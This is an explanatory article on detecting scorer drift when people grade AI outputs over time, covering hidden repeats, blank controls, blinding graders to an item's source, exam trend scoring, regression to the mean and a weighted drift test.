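# Detecting scorer drift in AI evaluations with hidden repeats and blank controls

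## What scorer drift is and how repeated items reveal it

Developers of AI systems often pay people to score the systems' outputs, such as how well a summary reads, whether an answer would help the person who asked, or whether a synthetic voice sounds natural. These graders (older studies call them raters, observers or annotators) score new samples for weeks or months, and the developer uses the trend in their scores to judge whether the system is improving. This assumes that the graders' standards don't change. Scorer drift is a change over time in the score that graders would give to the same output. Evaluators look for it by mixing items with a known history or quality into the new work, without telling the graders which items those are.

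If a chatbot's answers average 6.0 out of 10 in March and 6.4 in June, the averages alone can't show why the score rose. The model may have improved, or June's questions may have been easier. The graders may have become more lenient, or more lenient graders may have replaced some of March's. The June answers may also have been better by chance, since a chatbot's answers to the same question vary in quality.

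The solution is to keep March's answers. In June, the evaluators mix them unchanged with the new answers, and the graders score them all without knowing which month each came from. Suppose the graders now give March's answers an average score of 6.3.

| | Scored in March | Scored in June |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March's answers | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| June's answers | (did not exist yet) | 6.4 |

The text is identical across the top row, so about 0.3 of the rise comes from the scoring. The graders and the weeks are identical down the right-hand column, which leaves 0.1 for the model, before allowing for noise. Attributing that 0.1 to the model is justified only if both months used equally hard questions. Testing organisations commonly rescore written exam answers in the same way. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025) point out in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* that a change in scoring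 between two occasions can bias the estimate of how much the results themselves changed.

The 0.3 rise may still have two causes. Suppose five graders each averaged 6.0 in March, and two newcomers had replaced two of them by June. If the three who stayed now give March's answers an average of 6.1, their standards have moved by 0.1. For the group to average 6.3, the two newcomers must average 6.6 on the same answers, and their greater leniency accounts for the other 0.2.

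Subtracting 0.3 also means assuming that June's graders are 0.3 more generous to every answer, old or new. If they have become more generous mainly towards long answers, and the new model writes longer ones, 0.3 is too small a correction for June.

### What goes into a score

Each of the rival explanations corresponds to a term in a simple sum:

score = quality of the system + difficulty of the input + luck of the output + severity of the grader + drift + noise

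Each term is a number of points and can be negative. The evaluator wants to measure the quality of the system, which is the average score its outputs would earn over many runs and inputs from graders of ordinary strictness who keep to their starting standards. A hard input lowers the score and an easy one raises it. The luck of the output is the difference between this output's score and the average the same unchanged system would earn on the same input. The spread of those differences is the system's run-to-run variation.

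Severity is how low or high a grader scores on average compared with other graders of the same material. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2025) point out in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* that two equally good models can get different scores because one had a harsher grader. Drift is how far the graders' standards have moved since the start. Grader noise is the unsystematic difference between two scores that one grader gives to the same output, such as a 6 on Tuesday and a 7 on Thursday with no trend.

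Published versions of the sum include the terms their data can support. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) study an AI agent that interviews job candidates and model a score as the agent's state plus the reviewer's severity plus noise. They include the difficulty of the individual interview in the noise and assume that severity stays constant. Averaging over a batch of interviews reduces the noise but leaves severity, weighted by the share of the batch that each reviewer scored. A change in who does the scoring therefore moves the average just as a change in the agent would. For exam grading, Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, describes a model with separate terms for the examinee's ability, the difficulty of the task, the individual grader's severity, and the graders' average severity at each point in time.

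A steady bias does much less harm to a trend than a drift does. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation from Stanford AIMS Lab, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. Its readings are wrong, but they still correctly show that today is five degrees warmer than yesterday. Similarly, if graders are half a point too harsh in both March and June, the difference between the two months' scores is unaffected. But if the thermometer's error grew by a tenth of a degree every day, its readings would show a warming trend even when the temperature stayed the same.

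### Unlabelled items, hidden repeats and blank controls

Unlabelled items are outputs with no mark of the system, version or month they come from. A grader who knows that an answer comes from the new version may grade it more leniently or more harshly. In the averages, that difference in severity looks the same as a difference in quality. Removing the labels makes severity the same for old and new answers. To measure the labels' effect, an evaluator can have graders score some of the same answers with the labels on. Checks also need to be hidden. *Effects of Instructional Set and Experimenter Influence On Observer Reliability* (Taplin and Reid, 1973) found that graders work more carefully when they know that a check is under way.

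A hidden repeat is an output that a grader has already scored and receives again with no sign that it is a repeat. Subtracting the old score from the new one cancels the effects of the system, the input, the output and the grader, since these are the same both times. The difference that remains combines the drift between the two dates with the difference in noise between the two scores. Noise pushes scores up about as often as down, so over many repeats the average change estimates the drift, and the scatter around that average measures the noise. An anchor set is a fixed collection of saved outputs that graders score in every period, which puts the scores from March, June and September on one scale.

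Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, used hidden repeats in a study of "rather than", a verbal habit that has spread through AI-assisted research papers. Two graders read 1,000 passages containing the phrase and marked each use as annoying or legitimate, without seeing which paper or year it came from. They worked in two batches on different days. In each batch, 40 passages from early in a grader's order came back later under new identifiers.

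One grader changed the label on 19 of the 80 repeats, about a quarter, and the other changed 13, about a sixth. The first grader moved three repeats into "annoying" and four out of it, a balance that fits noise without drift. The second moved two in and none out, which is too few to conclude anything from.

The second grader, though, found 5.6 per cent of the uses from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0 per cent in the second. The grader may have changed, or the difference may come from the passages, which were not the same in the two batches. The repeats could not reveal a shift between batches, because each one was shown twice within the same batch, and a repeat can only reveal drift between its two showings. Graders are also poor judges of their own drift. The first grader thought they were growing more and more annoyed, but the overall rate of "annoying" labels shows no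 net shift.

The length of that stretch also matters because a grader who sees a repeat within minutes may answer from memory. In their experiment for *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie and colleagues (2023) left two weeks between showings. They also reviewed two earlier studies that varied the interval, and in both, graders agreed less with their earlier answers as the interval grew. Either fading memory or drift would produce that pattern.

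A standard might move for several reasons. Repetition can make a reader more sensitive to a fault, as Zamaraeva and colleagues note, and practice teaches a reader to spot patterns that did not stand out at first. They also cite experiments in which people widened a category as its members became rare, even when the experimenters had warned them about it. Graders may likewise start to count small errors as a system's gross errors disappear, and the score would then stay flat while the system improved.

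Some drift occurs because graders get better at the job. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), graders labeled social influence techniques in the same texts before and after a long annotation project. Agreement between a grader's earlier and later labels averaged 0.44 on a coefficient where 1 is perfect, with experts at 0.51 and the others at 0.39. These figures are low, but perfect agreement would have meant that the graders learned nothing from the project.

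Drift can also affect one part of a judgement but not another. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and name each one's function, in runs months apart. The expert placed the boundaries in much the same places each time, but the names differed in every myth. The study used only one reader and a few texts, but it gives a reason to measure the change on repeated items separately for each question on a scoring form.

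Repeated items can't show which of two standards was better, so an evaluator also needs items whose right score is known beforehand. The simplest is a blank control, which is an item known to lack the quality being graded or a pair known not to differ. Any score above the floor is an error, as is any consistent preference between two identical answers. Because there is no real quality or difference to detect, these errors reflect only the graders' severity, drift and noise. A blank needs no earlier score for comparison, so it can show that graders were too generous from the first day. A rise in false alarms on blanks between March and June is evidence of drift.

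*TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for how people and AI controllers cope together when something goes wrong, includes a check of this sort. Its three graders audited records of runs in which researchers had planted faults, along with fault-free records that served as blanks. They were unsure in nine of their 470 verdicts, all on records with a planted fault. However, they were confirming or rejecting labels the researchers had already proposed, which is easier than working out unaided that a record has no fault.

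Blanks don't test the middle of the scale. A grader may start scoring mediocre answers half a point higher and still give blank ones zero. Items of known quality higher up the scale, such as deliberately damaged good answers, test part of the range that blanks miss.

### Why agreement between graders misses a drift they share

Researchers usually check graders by having two of them score the same outputs at about the same time and comparing the scores. They much less often compare a grader's scores with that same grader's earlier ones. Abercrombie and colleagues searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found 56 that reported such a comparison.

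Comparing two graders' scores for the same output cancels the effects of the system, the input and chance variation in the output. It also cancels any drift the graders share. Suppose that in March one grader gives three answers 5, 6 and 8, and another gives them 5, 7 and 8. By June both have become more lenient by a point, so they would give the same answers 6, 7 and 9, and 6, 8 and 9. They agree as closely as before, but the average has risen by a full point. Graders can easily drift together because they follow the same revised guidelines, discuss difficult cases, and may all be getting used to the same newer chatbots outside work. Zhang and Esposito acknowledge that if both reviewers' standards had drifted together in their study, the result would look the same as a change in the agent, so they have to assume that this did not happen.

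A more elaborate statistical model cannot by itself separate scorer drift from a change in the system's quality. The model that Uto describes has a term for graders' average severity at each time. If it also let the system's quality change over time, raising June's quality by 0.4 and making June's graders 0.4 harsher would leave every predicted score the same. When graders score each output in only one month, the data fit both accounts equally well, however much data there is. Having graders score the same output in June and in another month distinguishes the accounts, because the output's quality cannot have changed.

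Agreement between scorers can improve even while their standards change. Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, estimated the severity of a group of exam graders in five successive periods and found the graders drifting towards the mean, which brings scores closer together. Kazdin (1977), in *Artifact, bias, and complexity of assessment*, had already warned psychologists that bias can distort agreement between observers, so high agreement is trustworthy only after the researcher has dealt with the bias.

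In a two-week experiment by Abercrombie and colleagues, 16 people labelled 50 items from each of four language tasks twice. They repeated their own label 74 per cent of the time, while two different people agreed 67 per cent of the time. The researchers had chosen items that earlier graders disagreed on, so graders would probably be more consistent on ordinary material. The researchers expected to find few items on which graders agreed with each other but not with their own earlier labels. One exception they suggested was a change in values across a whole population, such as the one that followed the #MeToo movement. About 9 per cent of the items fell into that group. With so few graders and only two weeks, chance is a more likely cause than a shared change of mind, but shared drift over a longer period would produce the same pattern.

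The usual measure of reliability for numerical scores is the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items. It ranges from 0 to 1. Suppose four answers have real qualities of 4, 6, 6 and 8. Their variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is 2. If noise pushes each score up or down by one point at random, it adds a variance of 1, so the intraclass correlation is 2 out of 3, or 0.67. If a better model then writes four answers with real qualities of 6, 7, 7 and 8, the real variance drops to 0.5. The correlation falls to 0.33 even though the grader is as careful as before, because the answers are closer in quality and harder to tell apart.

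Drift does not affect this correlation when the evaluator calculates it from a single month's scores. If a grader adds one point to every score in June, neither the spread of June's scores nor the correlation changes. Stanford AIMS Lab also treats reliability as a share of variance and warns that the analysis does not detect systematic bias.

### Scoring a saved output again and running the system again

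Repeating an item can mean rescoring a saved output or scoring a regenerated one, and the two measure different things. A saved output is the exact text, audio or transcript from an earlier run. When graders score it again, the system plays no part, so any change in the score comes from the grading. A regenerated output is the system's new response to the same input. Many AI systems choose their words partly at random, so an unchanged model can give a different answer on each run, as Stanford AIMS Lab notes, and the new answer may deserve a different score. The model may also have changed without notice, since a vendor can update what it serves under a fixed name, a risk that Zhang and Esposito raise about their own interviewing agent. If the regenerated answer scores half a point higher than the old one, the cause could be the graders, random variation in the output or a change in the model.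 Evaluators therefore need saved outputs to measure scorer drift. They can use regenerated outputs to find out how much the system varies between runs and, after subtracting the drift, whether it has improved.

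## Why graders must not know which items are checks or where they came from

Rescoring saved outputs measures drift only if graders treat the outputs like the rest of their work. In the early 1970s, psychologists found that this condition easily fails. Many of them relied on trained observers, who watched one child for a few minutes at a time and wrote down a code for each thing the child did, such as talking, crying or playing. Researchers usually measured the observers' accuracy during training or on announced days later, and assumed they were just as accurate the rest of the time.

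### The observers of the 1970s

Reid (1970) tested this assumption in *Reliability assessment of observation data*. At first the observers knew that Reid was comparing their codes with a set of correct ones, called the criterion. Later they believed that nobody could check them, but Reid continued the comparison in secret. Every observer became less accurate, and average agreement with the criterion fell by about 25 percentage points between the end of training and the first day of secret checking. The task was hard, with 33 categories of behaviour and reaction, and half the observers had trained for six hours or less.

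Taplin and Reid then varied whether and when observers expected to be checked. Eighteen students coded videotapes of mothers with their children, using 26 categories. They trained until they matched the criterion at least 70 per cent of the time on two consecutive days, then coded new stretches of tape. Six believed all checking had ended. Another six expected a check on about a fifth of their sheets, chosen at random after they had finished. The last six expected checks only on announced days, when they wrote "to be checked" at the top of each sheet.

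Average agreement dropped from 81 per cent on the last day of training to 65 per cent on the first day of real work, then stayed between 57 and 71 per cent. The three groups did not differ significantly overall, but the students with announced checks were more accurate on the two check days than on the days just before and after. The other two groups showed no significant rise on those days, so easier tapes probably don't explain the improvement.

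Some of the initial drop may have been unrelated to checking. Training stopped after two good days, and good days are partly luck, so the next day would tend to be worse anyway. The students also saw the tapes in a fixed order, and they were less accurate on stretches that called for a wider variety of codes. These problems don't affect the comparison between announced days and the days around them, although it includes only six people.

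A working paper by Reid and DeMaster (1972), *The Efficacy of the Spot-Check Procedure in Maintaining the Reliability of Data*, describes two even smaller trials. In the first, two students observed children in a preschool. After training, the researchers told them that they would always be watching different children, which made a comparison seem impossible, but they watched the same child for the last three observations of each day. Their agreement fell from 82 per cent on the last day of training to 27 per cent the next day, and it never rose above 42 per cent in the following nine days. In the second trial, two pairs of observers expected checks to be announced. They agreed 76 and 72 per cent of the time on the two days with announced checks, but only 57 to 66 per cent on the days with secret checks.

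Observers may also adjust to the person checking them. In *Measuring the Reliability of Observational Data*, Romanczyk, Kent and colleagues (1973) had two assessors check the same observers at the same time, each using a slightly different version of the behaviour code. When the observers knew which assessor was checking them, they consistently agreed more with that assessor than with the other. When they did not know they were being checked, they agreed substantially less with both assessors and recorded less disruptive behaviour than either did. The observers had at least three months' training and experience, and their code had only nine categories, so inexperience and a complicated code can't fully explain these results.

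Other studies found a much smaller drop, or none. In Wildman's *A Comparison of Two Training Procedures for Maintaining Inter-Rater Reliability*, 16 students using a nine-category code for disruptive behaviour reached 68 per cent agreement under open checks and 64 per cent under secret ones. In *Coding of interactions*, eight observers with a 150-hour training programme and weekly meetings showed no decline when the checks became secret. Thorough training and regular feedback may therefore prevent the drop, but an evaluator needs some hidden checks to know whether they have.

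An openly marked calibration item shows how graders score when they know they are being checked, not how they ordinarily score. For example, graders gave March's answers an average of 6.0 in March and 6.3 in June. If the evaluator had marked those answers as calibration items, the graders might have reread the guidelines, slowed down and given them 6.0 again. The check would have shown no drift, and the evaluator would have credited the model with the entire rise from 6.0 to 6.4, when only 0.1 of it came from better answers. If the graders also knew whose scores counted as correct, they might have copied that person's standards on the marked items and gone back to their own afterwards.

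The effect could be quite different in size for people grading AI outputs. A person scoring a chatbot's answer can read it twice and usually fills in only a few scales, whereas the observers had to keep up with moving children. The old experiments also mostly measured agreement, which falls when people get careless in any direction. Scorer drift is a shift in one direction, and the clearest evidence of one is the undercounting in the experiment by Romanczyk and colleagues. A grader who similarly misses errors when nobody seems to be checking will score answers too high.

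### When the label changes the score

Graders who can't tell which items are checks may still see where each item came from. Researchers measure the effect of this by changing only the name attached to a text.

Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, used a book by the French writer Raymond Queneau that retells one small story in 99 styles. They took 30 of these retellings in English translation and had GPT-4 write its own versions in the same styles. Then 556 people chose which passage in each pair better matched the intended style. Some saw no author labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw swapped labels. Thirteen language models did the same task.

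| Share choosing GPT-4's version | People | AI judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No labels | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| True labels | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped labels | 61.5% | 64.1% |

People were thus 13.7 percentage points more likely to choose the same AI-written passages when the label credited them to a human. The true labels reduced a modest preference for GPT-4's versions to no clear preference. Part of the effect may be due to Queneau's fame, because the human label named him and the translator. Haverals and Martin found a similar bias with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", but they tested those labels only on AI judges.

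*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) found that author labels had no reliable effect on readers' ratings of stories. Each of 254 readers saw one of two very short stories, both written by the AI model Claude, with a line naming a human author, a line naming Claude, or no author line. On a seven-point scale, the stories averaged 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with none. The label did change how long readers thought the story took to write, with a typical estimate of 148 minutes for the "human" author and 6 minutes for the AI.

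The two results are compatible. Haverals and Martin put two labels side by side and forced a choice, which makes authorship hard to ignore. Todasco and Cesare showed one label above one story, and 43 of their original 300 participants could not correctly recall it afterwards and were left out of the analysis. Their study was also too small to detect a minor penalty. Calculated from the published averages and spreads, the 95 per cent interval for the gap between the human and AI labels runs from about −0.2 to +0.6 points. An evaluator trying to detect an improvement of 0.1 points therefore can't assume that the label has no effect.

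Like any bias, the effect of a label distorts a trend mainly when it changes over time. Todasco and Cesare found that the effect depended on the reader. People with a low opinion of AI were less willing to recommend a story labelled as AI-written than one labelled as human, but people with a high opinion were not. If the graders' opinion of AI changes over several months, or if graders with different opinions replace some of them, the label's effect changes too, and the scores of labelled items drift.

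Most evidence on how the names of particular models affect scores comes from AI judges. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude evaluated one another's blog posts under true names, false names and no names. In one comparison, Claude's text scored 60 per cent under its own name and 18 per cent under Gemini's. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) argues that such shifts could reflect the reputations of real models rather than a judge's preference for itself. Either explanation gives an evaluator reason to hide the names.

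In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, Klesel and Messer (2026) let 365 people choose between a large language model and a smaller, "eco-friendly" one. Those who chose the smaller model reported lower quality and satisfaction, which Klesel and Messer call a placebo effect. This is weaker evidence than randomly assigned labels would give, since people who choose the greener option may also rate things differently.

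### What to hide, and how it leaks

Removing the model's name from the screen is the easy part of blinding graders. There are at least five things a grader should not know about an item, and a grader could learn each of them in several ways.

| What to hide | How graders may find out | What the evaluator can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| That the item is a repeat | An old identifier, a block of repeats at the end of a batch, a memorable passage | Give repeats new identifiers and mix them in with new items |
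| Which system produced it | File names, a system that names itself in its answer, typical layout or favourite phrases | Remove names and show every answer in the same layout |
| Which version produced it | Version numbers, a batch that arrives just after an announced release, a sudden change in length | Put old and new versions in every batch |
| When the system produced it | Time stamps, references to recent events | Remove time stamps and choose questions whose answers do not depend on the date |
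| What result the evaluator expects | A briefing about the "improved" model, a running average, another judge's score next to the item | Give the same neutral briefing throughout and hold back results until scoring ends |

Evaluators should remove names and standardise the layout before graders first score an answer, then save the cleaned version for reuse. If they clean answers scored in March only when repeating them in June, graders will score two different versions. How far apart to place repeats and how to disguise them depend on the material.

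Human reviewers worked under similar restrictions in *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026), a study of whether language models can write a plausible next user message in a conversation. The reviewers did not see the model's name, information about the dataset, the reference version of the user's message, or the labels and reasons that AI judges had already given. A reviewer who sees an earlier verdict may go along with it.

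There is less evidence on whether knowing the expected result biases observers. *Field evaluation of observer bias under covert and overt monitoring* compared five observers who knew which families were in therapy, and when their treatment began, with two who did not. The informed observers did not noticeably bias their records towards the expected result. However, they recorded more deviant behaviour in every kind of family when they knew about the checks. This could be chance, since there were only seven observers and they may have differed from the start. Taplin and Reid found that students trained by the professor in charge were less accurate than those trained by either of two graduate students. They suggested that the professor, who had run the earlier study of the problem, somehow conveyed an expectation that accuracy would fall. They did not test this, but it is a reason to keep the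 person who briefs the graders from knowing which result the developer hopes for.

A model's style is harder to hide than its name, because style is part of what graders are scoring. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight AI models ranked answers to 200 medical questions and placed their own answers about 1.2 positions too high, even with all names hidden. Showing the names reduced this bias by about 0.1 positions. The models may have recognised their own writing or just preferred answers written in a similar style. Human graders have no answers of their own to favour, but after thousands of items they may well recognise a model by its headings, the length of its answers or its usual closing offer of help.

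Graders who can tell that an answer is old may score it differently, which distorts the measurement of drift. Suppose that March's answers scored 6.0 in March, and that June's graders are 0.5 points more generous but take 0.2 off March's answers because they recognise them as the work of an outdated model. They will give those answers 6.3, and the evaluator will conclude that drift was 0.3. June's answers, which scored 6.4, will then be adjusted to 6.1, which looks like a small improvement on 6.0. The correct figure is 5.9, so the model has become slightly worse.

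An evaluator can check for this problem by asking graders, once they have finished, to guess which system or version wrote each answer. Guesses no better than chance are reassuring. Accurate guesses are harder to interpret, because people may infer the source from the quality. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) found that when pictures carried no label, people tended to credit the ones they liked to human artists, whatever the true source. Similarly, graders who expect a new model to be better may attribute the better answers to it. If the new model is better, many of those guesses will be right even though nobody recognised its style. A fairer test asks graders to guess the source of old and new answers that earlier graders scored equally.

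### Whether hidden checks deceive graders

Hidden checks can look like a trick on graders, and the experiments of the 1970s did involve lies. Taplin and Reid told their students that nobody else would code the same stretches of tape, and at the end gave them a cover story about the purpose of the experiment. Graders who discovered something similar might stop trusting the evaluator. If they thought their pay was at stake, they might also start keeping notes to make their second scores match their first, which would make repeats useless.

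The evaluator only has to keep secret which items are the checks. Before graders accept the work, the evaluator can tell them that some items will be repeats or have a known right score, roughly how many there will be, and how the results will be used. Graders have much less reason to keep notes if the evaluator pays for checks like any other items and promises not to dock anyone's pay over them.

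Researchers in other fields already announce checks without giving all the details. In *Nurses' knowledge and practices of physical restraints in intensive care units*, a study in Jordan, researchers told nurses that they would be observed, but not when or by whom. *Investigating the Impact of AI-Supported Self-Coaching as a Professional Development Model* (2026), a study of teacher coaching, used a second observer in at least 30 per cent of sessions, chosen at random, without telling the main observer which ones. The main observer could easily notice a second person in the classroom. Checks are easier to hide in AI evaluations, because a saved answer looks like any other answer on a screen.

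Telling graders about hidden checks in advance would defeat the purpose if it made them treat every item as a test for a while and then relax. The little evidence there is suggests that notice changes ordinary work less than one might expect. Taplin and Reid's students who expected random checks on a fifth of their sheets lost accuracy much as the others did. Partway through Reid and DeMaster's trial, the four observers happened to hear a psychology lecture that described an earlier study using the same deception. Their agreement rose almost to the training standard that day and dropped again the next. Groups of six and four are too small to rule out a moderate effect, but these results suggest that graders who know about hidden checks will still mostly score as they ordinarily do, and that the announcement alone won't keep them careful.

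Graders should hear that there are hidden checks before they score anything. If they first hear about them in June, they may score June's answers more carefully than they scored March's, and the announcement itself would then cause drift.

False labels are harder to justify than hidden repeats, because the evaluator has to tell graders something untrue. Todasco and Cesare had approval from their university's ethics board and told readers the truth afterwards. An evaluator who only wants to know whether labels affect scores can use true labels instead, which were enough to reveal an effect in Haverals and Martin's experiment.

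## Scoring old exam answers again to check a new year's graders

Testing organisations have the same problem as AI developers, on a much larger scale. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of American schoolchildren and reports whether their results are rising or falling. For its 2022 mathematics tests, 128 people graded about 2.1 million answers. NAEP reuses some questions year after year, often with different graders, so it has each year's graders score some answers from earlier years too. This check is called trend scoring.

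### How trend scoring works

The check begins in the first year, when graders score the answers and the organisation stores each answer with its score. That same year, a second grader also scores a random 5 per cent of the answers on large tests and 25 per cent on small ones, according to NAEP's *Science Interrater Agreement*.

When an exam question is reused, the organisation gives the new graders some of the old answers to score. The new graders must use the same written guide as the original graders. *Automated and Human Scoring in TIMSS* (Bookbinder, Tyack and colleagues, 2024) sets out this condition for TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science. A stricter guide would lower the new scores even if the new graders were no harsher than the original ones.

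Staff then cross-tabulate the old and new scores. McClellan, Donoghue and Gladkova (2023), in *Properties of Three Statistics Used to Monitor the Quality of Constructed-Response Scoring*, give an example that looks like this for 100 answers:

| | New score 1 | New score 0 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old score 1 | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Old score 0 | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The new graders repeated the old score on 84 of the 100 answers. They lowered eight scores and raised eight, so the average did not change. If they had raised 14 and lowered two, they would still have repeated 84 scores, but the average would have risen by 0.12.

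The usual way to test for such a shift is a paired t-test. Staff subtract the old score from the new one for each answer, average the differences, and divide that average by its standard error, which measures how much it would vary by chance. The result is 0 for the table above and about 3.1 for the version with 14 raised scores. Under the rule in NAEP's *t statistics*, graders had to stop whenever the result fell outside −1.5 to 1.5, and they resumed only when their trainer and supervisor had a plan to fix the problem. NAEP accepted that, with large samples, this rule would stop grading needlessly in about 15 per cent of checks.

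NAEP also compares the agreement between old and new scores with the agreement between two graders in the original year. The two figures should be within 8 per cent of each other for questions with two or three score levels, and within 10 per cent for those with four to six. Agreement on short answers can be very high. TIMSS's *Trend Scoring Reliability for the Constructed Response Items* lists averages of 97 to 99 per cent for fourth-grade mathematics in Australia, Bahrain, Canada and the Flemish part of Belgium in 2015, although agreement on one question in Bahrain was only 82 per cent. NAEP considers 60 per cent acceptable for a complex writing task with six score levels.

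If the new graders are more lenient, the organisation can retrain them. It can also adjust the new results by the difference between the two groups' averages, as Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* describes. Donoghue and Sgammato write that in bad cases it may have to treat the question as new or drop it from the comparison.

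Evidence on how much this matters in practice is mixed. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports a total drift effect of less than one point on essay tests with scales of more than 400 points. The company's business is scoring tests, so it has an interest in that finding, though the study appeared in a journal. In *The Effect of Year-to-Year Rater Variation on IRT Linking*, correcting for changes in the graders altered how many students counted as proficient in writing. Neither study found that graders' scoring drifted consistently in one direction.

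### How the choice of answers can look like drift

The paired t-test can give a badly wrong result if staff pick the old answers by their scores. Donoghue and Sgammato show this with three samples of 100 answers to a question scored 1 or 2. In every sample, half of the answers with each old score get a new score of 1 and half get a 2. The samples differ only in how many old 1s and 2s they contain.

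| Old scores in the sample | Average old score | Average new score | Change | t |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 ones, 50 twos | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 ones, 90 twos | 1.9 | 1.5 | −0.4 | −6.83 |
| 80 ones, 20 twos | 1.2 | 1.5 | +0.3 | +4.66 |

The new graders appear steady in the first sample, much harsher in the second and much more lenient in the third, though they treat each kind of answer identically in all three. (The printed version seems to have its headings for old and new scores swapped, which reverses the signs.)

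More reliable graders produce the same problem on a smaller scale. In the example from McClellan and colleagues, the new graders give a 1 to 90 per cent of the answers that originally scored 1 and to 40 per cent of those that originally scored 0, just as a second grader would have in the original year. If 80 per cent of the sample originally scored 1, as in the full set of answers, 80 per cent of the new scores are also 1s. With 90 per cent original 1s, the new scores are only 85 per cent 1s, so the new graders look harsher than the old ones. With 70 per cent original 1s, the new scores are 75 per cent 1s, so the new graders look more lenient.

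The sample also affects measures of agreement. One common measure, Cohen's kappa, subtracts the agreement that two graders would reach by chance. It is 0.50 for the first of these samples, 0.41 for the second and 0.525 for the third. Raw agreement moves the other way, at 84, 87 and 81 per cent. An organisation that looked only at kappa might pay to retrain graders who had not changed.

Despite this, organisations have a good reason to pick answers by score. If few students earned the top score in the first year, a random sample will contain almost none of their answers. When a later year's students do better, staff have too few old answers to check how the new graders award the top score. NAEP therefore picks some answers in proportion to how often each score was originally given, and takes extra ones from the rare score levels.

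### Regression to the mean

The false drift in these examples comes from regression to the mean. A score is partly luck, so answers chosen for their high scores include more lucky ones than unlucky ones. That luck does not carry over when someone scores them again.

Suppose a chatbot wrote 160 answers in March. On a ten-point scale, 40 deserve a 5, 80 a 6 and 40 a 7. Graders give an answer the score it deserves half the time, one point too many a quarter of the time, and one point too few a quarter of the time. On average, 50 answers will then score 7 or 8. Of these, 20 deserve a 6, and 10 deserve a 7 but got an 8. If graders with the same standards score the answers again, the averages will be as follows.

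| Answers picked for rescoring | First score | Second score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The 50 that scored 7 or 8 | 7.2 | 6.6 |
| The 50 that scored 4 or 5 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| All 160 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

An evaluator who kept only the best answers would see a drop of 0.6 points and blame the graders. If June's graders were 0.3 points more generous, they would give those answers 6.9, and the evaluator would conclude that they had become 0.3 points harsher. Another choice of answers could produce a false drop of exactly 0.3 points, which would cancel out the drift and hide it. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (Donoghue, McClellan and Hess, 2022) showed how much the choice of answers can distort both the t-test and the rate of agreement.

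How far the scores fall back depends on the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation that comes from real differences between answers. It is 0.5 in this example, so the best answers lose half of their 1.2-point lead over the average, or 0.6 points. If it were 0.9, they would lose only about 0.12 points.

Taking equal numbers of answers from every score level causes the same trouble when scores bunch at one end. If most of a chatbot's answers score 8 or 9, the sample will contain a far larger share of low scores than the full set. Many of those low scores were bad luck, so the average will rise when graders score the answers again.

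### Comparing answers with the same first score

One possible fix is to give the oversampled scores less weight so that the sample matches the full set of answers. Donoghue and colleagues found that this removes the bias from the average but does not guarantee that the usual significance test will be accurate.

Donoghue and Sgammato's remedy uses the second scores from the original year. In the example, some of the answers that first scored 7 in March also got a score from a second March grader, and those second scores average 6.5 because of regression to the mean. If June's graders have kept March's standards, their scores for answers that first scored 7 should also average 6.5. Any difference from 6.5 beyond chance is drift. The evaluator makes the same comparison at every score level and combines the results.

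Here is how it might look if June's graders had become more generous, mainly towards weak answers:

| First score in March | Share of March's answers | Average second score in March | Average score in June | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 6.25% | 5.0 | 5.7 | +0.7 |
| 5 | 25% | 5.5 | 6.0 | +0.5 |
| 6 | 37.5% | 6.0 | 6.3 | +0.3 |
| 7 | 25% | 6.5 | 6.6 | +0.1 |
| 8 | 6.25% | 7.0 | 6.9 | −0.1 |

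The version of the test that performed best in their study combines the levels like this:

E = Σ wₖ(Nₖ − Oₖ) / √(Σ wₖ²sₖ²)

Here k is a first score, such as 7, and Σ sums over all first scores. Nₖ is the average new score of the answers first scored k, and Oₖ is the average second score that such answers got in the original year. The weight wₖ is the share of the original year's answers first scored k, so common scores count most even if the evaluator picked many rare ones for rescoring. The top of the fraction is therefore the drift for the original year's mix of answers, which is 0.3 points here.

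In the denominator, sₖ is the standard error of the difference at level k, so the denominator is the standard error of the combined drift. If sₖ were 0.2 at every level, the denominator would be about 0.105 and E would be about 2.9. The evaluator would then conclude that standards had changed, because without drift E would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only about 5 per cent of the time.

### How well the test works

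Donoghue and Sgammato tried the tests on simulated scores, where they knew whether the standards had changed. Each simulated answer had a fixed quality, which set its chances of getting each score. They varied the number of answers from 50 to 1,000 and the number of score levels from two to five. They also varied how hard it was to get a high score in the first year, how much harder or easier it later became, and how sharply the scoring separated good answers from bad ones in each year. They picked the answers in proportion to the first year's scores, in equal numbers from each level, or half by each method. They ran each of the 78,750 combinations 1,000 times.

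When the standards had not changed, the paired t-test gave about the right number of false alarms for proportional samples, far too many for samples with equal numbers from each level, and generally too many for mixed samples. The weighted test's false-alarm rate was between 2.1 and 2.2 per cent for all three kinds of sample, which is lower than it needs to be for a test at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

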